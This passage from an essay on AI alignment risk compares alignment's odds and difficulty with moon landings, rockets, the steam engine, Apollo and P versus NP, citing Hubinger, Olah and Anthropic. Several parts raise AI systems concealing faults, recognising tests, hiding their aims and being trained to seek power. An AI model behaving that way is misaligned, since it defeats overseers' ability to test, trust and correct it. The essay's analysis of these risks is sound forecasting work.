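| The system may conceal its faults | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Developers can run many more tests | 1 | 4 |
| AI can help with safety research | 1 | 5 |
| Higher stakes encourage more care | 2 | 4 |
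| Combined | 1/10 | 20 |

The pessimist's factors resemble the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Yudkowsky thinks the change from weaker AI to superintelligence would be much greater than the one from NASA's test chambers to space, and that the odds depend heavily on the builders' attitude. He writes that space probes succeed more often than not, but he would give less than a 10% chance of success to a team that thought software updates had solved the problem of repairing a distant probe.

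A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports the optimist's case, arguing that today's models are fairly intelligent and very well aligned, so developers can use them to monitor the next generation.

| Starting class | Unadjusted | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landings by newcomers | 14% | 2% | 77% |
| New rockets | 57% | 12% | 96% |
| Crewed spacecraft | 91% | 50% | 99.5% |

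With these numbers, the adjustments matter even more than the starting class. The optimist gets at least 77% from every class, and the pessimist gets at most 50%.

The factors also depend on each other. Even a million tests are of little use if the AI recognises them, and an AI's research is less useful if the AI might be hiding its aims. If the optimist accepts the pessimist's factor for concealment and therefore stops counting the extra tests, the estimate based on new rockets falls from 96% to 73%. It falls to 35% if the optimist also stops counting help from AI. Evidence about whether AI systems can conceal their faults would therefore help settle this disagreement more than data from another hundred rocket launches.

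Some researchers estimate the risk without a reference class. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, recalls his early 2024 estimates of the chance that each of three problems would be catastrophic.

- **Learning to predict text** might by itself produce a misaligned AI. He gave this 5–10% and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
- **Further training** might bring out a harmful personality that the AI had learned to imitate. He gave this 10–15%.
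- **Training on long tasks**, such as running a company, might reward an AI for seeking resources and power. He gave this 20–25% and still considers it the most worrying.

Hubinger does not combine these figures. If the problems are independent, taking the lower figure for the first and the middle of the range for each of the others gives about a one in three chance that at least one is catastrophic.

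### Steam engine, Apollo or P versus NP

Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, drew a graph that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of other problems. Its scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

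Hubinger thinks alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, and he expects them to manage that. But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because developers have not yet faced the hardest problems. People can still check current AI's work, and the misaligned models found so far have been bad at hiding their misalignment.

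*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) tries to quantify the scale by estimating how many years of full-time work each problem has taken.

| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, unsolved | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

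The essay's author got these rough figures from chatbots, and two chatbots gave very different answers for AI safety. The low figure for P versus NP also shows that the scale does not measure work alone, since more money and people might not help with a problem that needs a new idea. The author guesses that alignment is harder than steam engine safety but probably easier than Apollo. He also guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of the work, and he doubts they will finish in time.

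If alignment is as hard as Apollo, people can solve it, but only with far more work than they have done so far. Apollo and the rocketry behind it took about 350 times as much work as AI safety has, using a middle estimate of 10,000 person-years for AI safety. The essay puts Apollo's cost at roughly $200 billion in today's money, about 15% of the value Scripps News reported for Anthropic after its stock market debut. AI might do much of the work, but people would still have to plan and check it.

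Six of the seven Apollo missions sent to land on the Moon did so, but a one in seven chance of failure would be far too high if failure killed everyone. An effort the size of Apollo would not guarantee AI developers even that success rate. Apollo's engineers could destroy engines on test stands and fly the rocket without a crew, and a budget of the same size would not give AI developers an equally safe way to test superintelligence.

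The same objection applies to the easier end of the scale. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, points out that inventors improved steam engines over many decades of failures. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's 1769 steam-powered vehicle had no brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Even a comparatively easy problem like this would have been deadly if such a mistake had killed everyone.

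Commenters on the reply disagreed about what the scale measures. One took it to mean the total effort alignment needs, however many tries that involves. On that reading, the scale does not show how likely a first critical try is to succeed. Another thought that "steam engine" already meant a world in which developers do not have to succeed on the first try.

Developers may also be unable to tell where on the scale they are. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. It concluded that the company should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence otherwise.
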